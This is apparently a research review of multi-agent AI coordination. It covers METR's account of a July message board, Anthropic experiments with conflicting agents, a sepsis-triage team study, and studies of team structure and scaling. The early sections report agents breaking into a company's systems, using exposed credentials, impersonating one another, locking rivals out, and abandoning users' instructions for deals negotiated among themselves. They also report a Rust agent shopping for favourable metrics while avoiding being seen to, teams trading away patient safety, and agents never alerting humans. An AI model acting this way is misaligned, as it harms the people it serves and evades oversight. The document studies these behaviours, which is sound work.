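Mailboxes helped only once other agents adopted them. Within minutes of creating its own mailbox, 23619E tried to write to 23619B's, but found that it didn't have one and sent an ordinary message instead. About five hours later, 23619B used 23619E's mailbox, and by July 11 it had set up its own. METR counted 19,504 messages in mailboxes and similar folders up to July 13.

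Even with mailboxes, any agent could post under any name. At about 07:00 on July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted response. A different agent worried about deliberate impersonation. CDA23, a leading coordinator that day, then announced that future GO messages would need a signature.

Each signer published a key that readers could use to check its signatures. The first key appeared at 07:33, and by 09:51 agents had published keys for 19 identities. Those identities sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day, 90 of them from the identity that had published the first key.

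A valid signature shows that a message comes from whoever holds the matching secret key, but not that the holder is trustworthy or that the agent which first claimed a name had a right to it. The signature is also only useful if readers check it. One agent verified the first three signed messages and reported this to the board. Another wondered whether to verify a signature that seemed to come from an agent called FRESHX, but ran the script without doing so and then reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorisation.

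### When the instructions conflict

The July conventions worked as well as they did partly because the agents wanted broadly the same thing. In an Anthropic experiment, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, so only one could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose.

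Anthropic distinguishes three ways an episode could be settled: one agent could win by force by locking the others out, all but one could give up, or all three could agree on a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out.

In many of the truces, agents removed their harmful code and left notes apologising for the sabotage, explaining that their instructions conflicted, and asking for a human to step in. But the more capable models did not always start more peacefully. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before later agreeing to a truce. The 98% figure describes how episodes ended, and some had been violent before that.

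Several groups of agents running on Mythos 5 settled their conflict with a contest over which version of the program performed best. The agent writing in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions in favour of an agreement the agents had negotiated among themselves.

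### When nobody checks the whole

Agents that avoid every collision can still produce something harmful if each checks only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with designed teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

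No program could meet both the safety requirement and the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Even with no false alarms, treating 27 patients and discharging 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs, and teams gave up more than single agents did. On Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points on two less capable models.

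Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to hold back in an emergency when others could help. This can happen at two stages in a team of agents. Perhaps no agent runs the complete program on real data, so none learns that it misses patients. Or an agent sees the failures but leaves them to another agent, explains them away or ignores them. An AI model that read the transcripts found that teams tested the complete program less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered.

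Averaged over five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix, the difference shrank to 4 points, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. They may not have caused it, because the researchers did not assign them at random. In a second task, where agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of a smaller gap, and that share could be due to chance.

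Several obvious remedies proved unreliable: having the programmers review one another's work, telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, and putting everyone in a group chat. In the sepsis task, even telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap.

Naming one safety lead worked better. On the researchers' instructions, the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the complete program and allowed it to change any file. In the sepsis task, this increased the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, slightly more than replacing the team with a single agent did. In the news task, a safety lead alone made almost no difference. The most reliable remedy across both tasks was to combine a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

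All these teams ran on Claude models and people had designed their roles, so the results apply to self-organised groups only by analogy. The July agents named owners, but the ones METR describes looked after files and lines of work, and none had the job of asking whether a project should go ahead.

### When the shared goal is wrong

On the July board, agents occasionally stopped one another on ethical grounds. One agent found e-mail credentials on a machine it was using and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), so it asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Another agent, 38148C, vetoed the e-mail for that reason, and the first agent obeyed.

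Agents had broken into the machine. The agent that cast the veto has the same handle as the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and later the first way into the company's systems. The veto spared one person an unwanted e-mail, but the attack on the company went ahead.

Peer checking worked best when agents could compare a claim with something they observed. They noticed overwritten files, missing colleagues and failed predictions. V8SAME tested the shortcut to the flags by comparing its result with a real flag, and confirmed that it worked. But none of them could observe the imagined judge, and some warned newcomers that looking at the flag for their own task could spoil their chances. An agent that heeded this warning could miss an easy pass. More checks by copies of the same model, which had read the same paper, would probably have led to the same mistake.

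Agents' respect for the board's rules could also make a harmful step look acceptable. One agent that had gained access to credentials for a cloud service noted that they had no HOLDs on them and that the board did not forbid using them outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to find out what the credentials gave access to.

The agents did not ask anyone outside the group, though an outsider could have questioned the whole enterprise. When METR had AI agents search all the transcripts, they found only three to six genuine cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of these agents did so. One that had come across exposed credentials reasoned that reporting them was not its task. The sepsis teams behaved similarly, although an agent working alone might have reasoned the same way. Other agents saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one. Some treated the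 board as the proper authority. When one agent saw a private key in a log, it asked the board for urgent containment, although another agent on the board had presumably put the key there.

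## What structures do agents build when experimenters leave the choice to them?

The coordinators, lanes and small teams of July 2026 all formed on one board and largely around one mistaken belief, so it is hard to tell which circumstance produced which structure. Experimenters can change one circumstance at a time, but the prompts and rules they must write may already describe the structure that the agents later appear to invent.

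### Two simulated towns

In a well-known early example, *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), 25 agents lived in a simulated town for two game days. The researchers put a Valentine's Day party into the initial memories of one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, and no other agent knew about it at the start. Two days later, 13 agents knew. The researchers had asked every agent about the party and, for each yes, searched that agent's memory for the conversation in which it had heard the news, and they found that none of the 13 had made it up.

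Isabella also gathered materials and got other agents to help decorate the café. Five of the twelve invited agents came. Three of the others said they had other plans, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. The agents arranged the invitations and the help themselves, but people had decided that there would be a party and that Isabella would organise it. Park and colleagues suspected that the model's training had made the agents too agreeable, since Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for the party, even ones that didn't suit its character.

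In *Project Sid*, the developer Altera (2024) looked for division of labour among agents. It placed groups of 30 agents in a Minecraft village for 20 minutes, all with the same personality and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. The agents took on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and mostly kept to them. The roles affected what they did, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences. When Altera removed the software module that let agents keep track of one another, they all took on similar roles and did not stick to them.

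Much of this came from the prompts. Every few seconds, the software gave each agent a summary of what the others were doing and the option to change its subgoal. The same prompt told the agent to keep its subgoal unless it had already achieved it, which must account for some of the persistence. The agents' memories listed farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, so farmers and miners were obvious choices. A village whose goal mentioned "strong defenses" had scouts and strategists, and an artistic village had curators and collectors.

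A language model assigned the role names afterwards, based on the agents' subgoals. It labelled one agent an engineer because it worked on "advanced farming techniques", though Altera concedes that this agent could also count as a farmer. The agents themselves mainly spread out over the available jobs, and the trial without the module suggests that they could do this only if they knew what the others were doing.

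### A fixed order with free choice of role

What agents can see of one another's work is also central to Victoria Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*. She gave groups of agents written tasks, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. She varied the protocol, meaning the rules for who chooses the roles and what each agent sees beforehand. The experiments covered eight models and eight protocols. The paper's summary gives a total of 25,000 task runs, but the experiments listed in the paper add up to about 20,810.

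The paper reports four of the protocols in detail. These are their scores in a pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini:

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What agents know when they choose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | The coordinator knows only the task | 0.640 |
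| Broadcast | Each agent, all at once | What the others say they intend to do | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent, all at once | Which roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Under the sequential protocol, the first agent reads the task, picks a role and does its part. The next agent reads the task and the first agent's work, then picks whatever role seems missing. An agent with nothing to add can skip the task. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, in which each team picks players knowing all the earlier picks.

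The sequential protocol scored 0.724, 44% higher than full autonomy at 0.503. In a later comparison with 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 0.875, 14% higher than the centrally controlled coordinator protocol at 0.767. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, its advantage over the coordinator was about 12%.

A separate language model rated each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, and the score is the total divided by 16. The percentages above depend on this unusual scale, whose minimum is 0.25 instead of zero. Out of 16 points, the sequential protocol scored about 3.5 more than full autonomy and about 1.7 more than the coordinator. No human rated the answers, and all the tasks were synthetic. Dochkina also warns that language-model judges may favour long-winded answers.

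The 44% can't be attributed to free choice alone. Agents under the shared protocol could choose their roles, but they couldn't see what the others were doing on the current task, so they duplicated roles. Another test separated the two factors better by comparing free with fixed roles in groups of eight. Free choice raised the score by 3.5% with Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it by 9.6% with GLM-5.

Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves. But GLM-5, which did worse with free roles in that test, still gained 12% when it used the sequential protocol instead of a coordinator. Seeing other agents' finished work probably helps agents more than choosing their own roles.

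The paper also reports "spontaneous hierarchy formation", measured as the length of the longest chain of agents that depend on each other's work. This doesn't show whether any agent has authority over another. An agent that merges lists compiled by others depends on them, for example, even if none of them has given an order. The chains were short, with an average length of 1.22 for the simplest tasks and 1.56 for the hardest, and a dip to 1.06 in between. In one set of experiments the average grew from 1.0 to 2.0 as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents, and in another it stayed at 1.0 throughout.

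Groups of eight agents used 5,006 different role names over the experiments, but this count may overstate how much they specialised, because a new name need not mean a new kind of work. The agents also chose roles afresh for each task instead of keeping the same ones. Roles were more stable in experiments where agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks to match, with an index of role stability rising from 0.75 with 4 agents to 0.91 with 64. To stay specialised, agents seem to need something that carries over from earlier work, such as a skill profile or, in *Project Sid*, a subgoal that the agent keeps.

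### Hubs and relays from a limit on reading

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave agents a reason to centralise by making it hard for them to read one another's messages. Each decision had three options. The facts that all the agents knew pointed to a wrong option, and their private facts pointed to the right one only when combined.

Suppose agents A, B, C and D have to choose a site for a clinic, and the facts they all know favour the north site. A also knows the north site floods, and B knows its access road will close. C knows the south site has become cheaper, and D knows a bus line will soon reach it. None of these four facts alone outweighs the case for the north site, but together they do.

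Each agent can post its private fact in a message, but it has the right to open only one message from another agent. It can give away this right. An agent that holds all four private facts may post an analysis, which everyone else receives without using a reading right.

If nobody gives away a right, A opens B's message and knows two of the four facts. The others know no more than that, and the group will probably choose the north site. If B and C give their rights to A, A can open three messages and learn all four facts. It then posts an analysis in favour of the south site, which the others can follow. A has become a hub, the agent that gathers all the information.

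He and colleagues then capped the number of reading rights an agent could hold, so that no agent could collect all the facts directly. Suppose the cap is two. C gives its right to A. B opens C's message and forwards C's fact with its own. A opens B's combined message and D's message, and again has all four facts. B has acted as a relay, and the group has formed a two-level tree.

Groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents built both hubs and relays without being told to. When transfers were unlimited, agents gave reading rights away in 61% of runs and a hub formed in 34.5%. Under the cap, most of the relays they built were two-level trees like the one in the example.

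| How the group organised | Accuracy, no cap | Cost, no cap | Accuracy, capped | Cost, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without transfers (no cap) or relays (capped) | 49.6% | 20.3 | 57.1% | 37.0 |
| Self-organised | 67.7% | 21.3 | 68.9% | 40.7 |
| Self-organised after a planning round | 82.2% | 18.3 | 67.7% | 44.4 |
| Following a prompt the model wrote from the rules | 87.9% | 9.2 | 73.2% | 40.2 |
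| Roles designed by the researchers | 86.3% | 11.3 | 80.2% | 10.8 |

The uncapped results cover 65 decisions, except those for the prompt, which the researchers tested in a separate batch of 56 of these decisions. The capped results also cover 56 decisions. Small differences between columns therefore mean little.

The planning round gave agents two steps to agree on roles before they read anything. Without a cap, it raised accuracy by more than 14 percentage points, nearly to the level of the designed hub. Many groups had apparently failed because their members didn't settle on the same hub, not because they couldn't think of using one. Planning did not help under the cap. A tree is harder to agree on because one agent must collect, another must forward, and they must act in the right order.

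### Why four agents cost as much as 21

Each cost in the table is the number of agents, answering alone, that would together generate as much text as the group. He and colleagues calculate it by dividing the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the group generates by the average for one agent answering alone. The self-organised group of four had a cost of 21.3, so its agents each generated, on average, more than five times as much text as an agent answering alone.

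Much of this text did not help solve the problem. The agents acted on a shared clock, and every active agent called the model at each step, even if it was only waiting for the hub. It also had to withhold its answer until step 16 unless an analysis arrived earlier. In groups with a planning round, about 26% of tokens went to waiting, 41% to negotiation, mostly over transfers, and only a third to the work itself.

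Self-organisation added little to the high cost. Groups that could not transfer reading rights already cost as much as 20.3 agents, and the freedom to transfer them added only about one more. The timing rules, which applied to both kinds of group, probably explain much of the rest. A designed hub may have cost less because it produced its analysis sooner, so the others could stop waiting.

The self-organised groups did better than a majority vote among a set of independent agents that cost the same to run. That vote was easy to beat, because each independent agent had only part of the private information and was usually misled into choosing the wrong option. The groups' accuracy was still 12 percentage points below the chance that at least one of those agents would answer correctly.

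### How much did the rules give away?

He and colleagues call the hubs emergent because nobody assigned the roles, but the rules strongly favoured hubs. Agents could transfer reading rights, only a fully informed agent could post an analysis, and the heading of each unread message stated whose private facts it contained. When the researchers gave the model a text of the rules and asked it to write instructions for its own group, it described the same hub.

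All six models tested worked under rules that implied hubs as a solution, but four never formed them and gpt-oss-120b did so in only 4.5% of runs. Size alone can't explain the difference, since gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the Qwen model that formed hubs most often.

The same model did much worse in another of the study's tasks, in which four agents had to divide up a search. They had to answer questions whose answers were scattered across many documents, and each agent could take only 12 actions, so none could open every relevant document. The agents could plan beforehand and claim documents on a shared board, but they still opened many of the same ones and answered only 20% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 86% when the agents had instructions that the model had written for its own group.

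The model could evidently devise a good division of labour when asked for one, but four copies working at the same time failed to arrive at it. He and colleagues chose questions that single agents running this model rarely got right, so other models might show a different gap.

### A manager with the power to reject work

The hubs in these experiments collected information but gave no orders. Managers also have authority over their teams, and Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested one form of it in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. A hierarchical team and a flat team each used product specifications and customer reviews to write one business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, for a total of 86 runs.

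Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and for each laptop both teams used the same model in each role. The first four worked in that order. The hierarchical team's manager could send work back up to twice per run with instructions on what to fix, while the flat team's manager could only comment.

Five language models judged the reports on a scale of 1 to 5. The flat teams scored higher on clarity of writing and on utility (4.72 against 4.62), which covered recommendations, analysis of causes and strategic depth. The effect sizes (the average difference within a pair of reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences) were 0.42 for utility and 0.34 for clarity, so the advantage was modest compared with how much it varied between laptops. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens.

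The difference arose during revision. The hierarchical team's writer produced a first draft that was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary and caution. When it revised, it typically kept 88% of the draft and added words such as "may" and "could". The finished hierarchical reports contained 53% more of these hedges. The writer complied with the manager even though there was no penalty for ignoring it, which resembles the ready obedience that Tomašev and colleagues warn about.

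The evidence has several weak points:

- The judges often disagreed, and the result for clarity just misses significance under a second standard test.
- Two people compared 20 pairs of reports. They preferred the flat version in 21 of 39 choices, and they disagreed with each other about as much as the models did.
- The managers differed in more than their authority. The hierarchical one reviewed the whole shared record, while the flat one saw only the latest piece of work.
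- More hedging might sometimes be justified, and the word count cannot tell justified caution from evasion.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work, but their data can't confirm this. Only the product specifications in the reports had a clear right answer, and both kinds of team got these almost entirely right.

People designed both teams, so the experiment cannot show which structure agents would choose. The flat team also had a structure, since its agents worked in a fixed order and each built on finished work, much like in Dochkina's sequential protocol. The results of both studies favour an order set by people over an agent in charge, and neither study found that agents do best without any structure.

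### When does an agent take the lead?

Agents seldom produce a single leader unless they have a special reason to centralise. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examines 707 runs in which agents on Qwen3.8-27B, the same model that formed hubs, shared a forum and had no assigned roles. In 149 of these runs, agents gave named teammates at least eight instructions. Only five of those 149 had one agent that gave most of the instructions throughout the run. More often, the agent that gave the most instructions wrote about a third of them, so several agents gave orders, as on the July board.

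All five exceptions were small teams trying to work out where and when a pollutant had entered groundwater. Each agent could submit a guess only once every 120 seconds, so chances to submit were scarce. In one five-agent team, a single agent led for five hours. It split up the work, set rules, settled disputes and gave each teammate a step in a relay.

That team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 out of 100 while the agent was in charge, and reached 73.05 after the agent's last post. This put the team fourth among ten of the same size, so having a leader brought no obvious advantage. The case suggests that agents centralise when something is scarce and one of them can ration it. Reading rights had a similar role in the hub experiment. But five runs on one task are little evidence, and the task may have encouraged leadership for some other reason.

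A central position is useful only if the right agent holds it. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), agents competed to chair their team, and their scores decided who won. One team began with a weak planner as chair. The planner passed subtasks to a stronger web-search agent, and the team used about twice as many model calls as that agent needed alone. Competition made the stronger agent chair, and it then did the work by itself. In another test, competition promoted a weak agent and the team's score fell from 21.5 to 15.1. People had written the rule for replacing the chair, so the agents did not come up with these changes of leader themselves.

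Agents were less likely to invent chains than any other structure. People set the order in Dochkina's sequential protocol and in the report-writing teams. In the experiment with reading rights, relays became the main structure only after the researchers made a single hub impossible. Agents specialised more readily than they formed chains, provided they could see what others were doing or had done. When agents all had to choose at once, or started searching the same documents together, they duplicated one another's work even when they were free to divide it.

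## Do teams that organise themselves achieve more than agents working alone?

A team of agents nearly always uses more computation than a single agent, so a higher score alone does not show that teamwork helped. A fair comparison gives both sides the same number of tokens, the same information and the same places to search. It also compares the team with several agents that each try the task without any contact with the others.

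Independent attempts belong in the comparison because trying often is an advantage in itself. If one agent solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* unconnected agents solves it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent has a 10% chance of success (*p* = 0.1), there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten agents working separately will succeed. A team of ten that succeeded half the time would therefore succeed five times as often as one agent, but less often than ten separate agents. This calculation assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer and that the agents' failures are unrelated, and often neither is true.

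A team's advantage can disappear when a single agent has the same number of tokens for reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require linking several facts in sequence. Under equal token limits, the single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which says that processing a message cannot add information about its source. An agent that reads a colleague's summary can learn no more about the evidence than the evidence contains, and may learn less. A single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read therefore has an advantage. By the same argument, they predict that teams catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text or when the team uses more tokens.

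### Anthropic's search for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 45 agents running on Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same prompt and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each searching a section of the code assigned by people.

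| | Group with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in the core directories | About 133 | 21 |
| Core flaws per million tokens | About 4.9 | 3.2 |

The group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but only three times as many per token. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core directories, the group's advantage shrinks to about 1.5 times, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable.

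This correction may understate the group's rate, because it still counts the tokens the group spent outside the core. If half the tokens were also spent outside the core, the group's rate inside it was still 9.9. Unlike the independent agents, the group also had a forum and could search wherever it liked. To separate the effects of these two differences, the experiment would have needed 45 agents with the same 27 million tokens and the same freedom to search, but no forum.

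The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, including 12 that the group also found. Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. The group did find 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, but the independent agents added only nine to the group's total.

The agents seem to have gained something from working side by side. They built tools for themselves, specialised in particular types of flaw, and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Agents running the model Opus 4.8 in the same arrangement found 41 flaws, so a forum does not produce such results with every model.

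### Building one program together

Agents that build a program together depend on one another much more than agents that search for flaws. A mistake in one part of the program can stop the other parts from working, while an agent that misses a flaw doesn't hinder the others' search.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The agents had no coordinator and no way to message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software made the second choose again. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passed 99% of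 the tests in most test suites. However, the programs it produced ran slowly, and it relied on an existing compiler, GCC, for one step of starting Linux.

Progress depended heavily on whether the work could be split among the agents. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to fix. Compiling the Linux kernel, however, was one giant task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the agents' compiler. Different agents now hit different bugs and could work in parallel again.

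So a person found the division of labour that the agents had missed. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. The project shows what a loosely organised team can build, but there was no single agent with the same budget to compare it with. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code performed worse than one alone.

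Anthropic's game-building groups of 10 to 80 agents also worked on one program together. The three prompts made little difference to the game, and every version had confusing controls and a pace no human player could follow. The groups differed more in how they worked, which Anthropic tracked with two measures.

The first measure is merged share, the fraction of pull requests merged by the end. An agent opens a pull request to propose a change to the common code, and the change becomes part of the program only when someone merges it.

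The second, code sharing, measures how far agents work on the same files. An agent's score is the average proportion of its files that others wrote, weighted by how much of each file the agent wrote. The group's score is that of the median agent. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent scores zero if no one else worked on any of its files.

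The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did worst. Groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, and the share they merged fell steeply as groups grew. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged share with relatively high code sharing.

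A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents avoid one another. Two changes conflict only if they touch the same code, so an agent that keeps to its own files can merge everything, even if its part does not fit the rest of the game. But low code sharing is not always a fault, since a team that divided the work well would also share few files. The difference is whether the parts work together, and the poor quality of the games suggests that neither merging nor code sharing is a good measure of this.

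### Does a larger group do better?

Adding people to a software project can lower its productivity, a problem engineers call the "mythical man-month". *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about agents, since communication and duplicated work can grow with the team. The evidence for a limit on useful team size depends on the task.

The largest self-organised groups in an experiment so far come from Microsoft Research. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, used ProgramBench, a test in which agents can run a program but not read its code, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. All agents had the same prompt, which told them to claim a piece of work, build it, check it, merge it and start again. There was no coordinator. On the five hardest tasks, after six hours, the average share of tests passed was as follows:

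| Agents | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% |
| 8 | 20.68% |
| 32 | 26.52% |
| 128 | 28.78% |

On one of these tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 agents and 55.06% with 1,024.

These gains took much more agent time. Zhan and colleagues gave every group six hours but did not equalise the number of tokens. They started the agents in stages, and on that schedule 1,024 agents could run for a combined total of about 4,800 hours, compared with 700 for 128 agents and 6 for one. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents multiplied agent time by almost seven and added 4 percentage points. They also did not compare the groups with multiple agents working separately, although 128 unfinished programs would be hard to combine.

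The groups were faster, which is worth paying for when there is a deadline. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within 30 minutes, 32 agents took an hour and 8 took an hour and a half. The single agent had still not reached 30% after two hours.

Larger groups also developed more elaborate ways of working. In the group of 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' code. An agent with finished work could contact a few of them, hand it to the first that replied and cancel the other requests, much like the bidding in Smith's contract net. But Zhan and colleagues picked these examples out of the transcripts, and larger groups produce more transcripts, so such examples would be easier to find even if group size didn't change how agents worked.

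In a study by the AI company Cohere, extra agents helped only with certain work. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested designed teams, in which a lead agent gave jobs to workers, on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The teams beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Workers were most useful before anyone had written code, when they could explore different parts of the unknown program at the same time. Teams whose lead used workers only for this exploration and then wrote the program itself scored as well as teams that used workers throughout, at half the cost.

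Samway and colleagues then gave a strong lead agent between 2 and 16 cheaper workers. When the workers explored and planned, the team's advantage over a single agent grew from 3.2% to 7.1% as workers were added. When they wrote or tested code, scores stopped improving beyond four workers. Extra planners kept discovering new things about the program, while extra programmers only split the same work into smaller pieces that the lead had to combine. Workers that wrote code helped more on another benchmark, where agents receive the outline of the program in advance.

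Letting the agents send messages to one another while they worked did not raise scores. Teams using the two stronger models scored about the same with messaging as without it, and teams using the weakest model lost 4 to 7 points. Most messages were reports to a lead that would receive the results anyway. A lead coordinated these teams, so the finding may not apply to groups without one.

On the written tasks in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, groups of more than 64 agents did no better. A plan for a company's security system can use only a limited number of contributions, whereas a program the size of pandoc has many features that agents can rebuild separately.

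### Copies fail on the same problems

Extra agents may also add little because they are too alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small open models in groups of up to 30 copies. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time. With 30 copies, at least one was right on only 54.4% of problems, because the copies tended to fail on the same ones. If their failures had been unrelated, at least one copy would almost certainly have solved any given problem.

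The groups realised little of even that potential. Voting selected the model's most common answer, which was hardly more accurate than a single agent's. When agents could read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy rose by 26.5 percentage points with one other agent and 26.6 with 29 others. Much of this gain probably came from a second chance to think, since the prompt asked agents to answer before explaining.

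A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent agents that a group of *N* is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. With ρ = 0.5, 30 agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no group is worth more than 2. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small trial to estimate how many of a group's agents contribute independent evidence, so that developers know when to stop adding agents. Mixing models is one way to lower the correlation. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents that differed in model, prompt or tools could match or beat 16 identical ones.

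The best evidence that a team can beat a single agent using a similar amount of computation also comes from mixed teams. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) let teams of three different models use 15 or 25 practice problems to work out how to assign roles and discuss a solution. The teams then used these methods on new problems. As a control, one model carried out all the roles in turn with about the same total computation.

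| | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| One model in all the roles | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Three copies of that model | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| Three different models | 66.7% | 72.8% |

In mathematics and physics, the mixed team was clearly ahead. On one competition problem, all three models began with a wrong answer. One then supplied the key idea, another corrected a counting error in it, and the third confirmed the result, which was correct. In knowledge and logic, the mixed team led by less than a point. On both sets of problems, three copies of a model did slightly worse than one working alone, so dividing the roles among copies did not help. Pappu and colleagues used older models because newer ones would have solved too many of the problems alone.

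### When no agent has all the facts

Teams should have an advantage when each agent knows something the others don't. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. As in the earlier clinic example, the shared facts favoured the wrong option and the private facts favoured the right one. The agents discussed the options and then voted.

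In 400 trials per model, groups of agents running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Their discussions settled on what every member already knew. The task was easy for a single agent with all the facts, which was right in nearly every trial.

Agents also struggle to defer to more expert teammates. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that self-organising teams fell short of their best member by up to 41.1% on machine learning benchmarks, even when the researchers told them which agent was the expert. The teams tended to average their members' views, and larger teams did so more.

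A single agent is therefore usually the better choice when it can read everything. A team is worthwhile when the facts cannot be brought together beforehand, and its success then depends strongly on which model the agents use. Mythos 5's result suggests that newer models may be overcoming the problem, but it comes from one model and one kind of test.

### What the July group achieved

Information was scattered in this way among the agents on the July board, since each could see only its own container and task. According to METR, the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar capability probably could not have reached alone. These milestones include shared tools, automatic monitoring of container resets, and some information about how scoring worked.

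The scoring experiments are the strongest case, because an agent working alone could not have used results that arrived after its run had ended. For the other milestones, METR had to judge how hard they would have been for one agent, and it acknowledges it would need further experiments to be sure.

The group did not reach its main goal, and its whole effort was aimed at a judge that did not exist. By July 13, it had found no general method for passing the test, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination had been a distraction. Some of it clearly achieved nothing, such as the forecasts of resets that never came and the search for scoring details on Hugging Face.

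A fairer comparison for the group of 1,200 would be 1,200 agents with the same tasks and budgets but no board, rather than one long-lived agent. Most of OpenAI's agents never used the board, which makes them a similar comparison group, but METR's analysis covers only those that did. Comparing the two groups' scores would still be misleading, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help.

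### Which tasks reward joint work?

Self-organised teams can achieve more than a single agent if they are allowed to spend more, particularly when time is short. At equal cost, the advantage is much less reliable, and whether there is one depends largely on the type of task.

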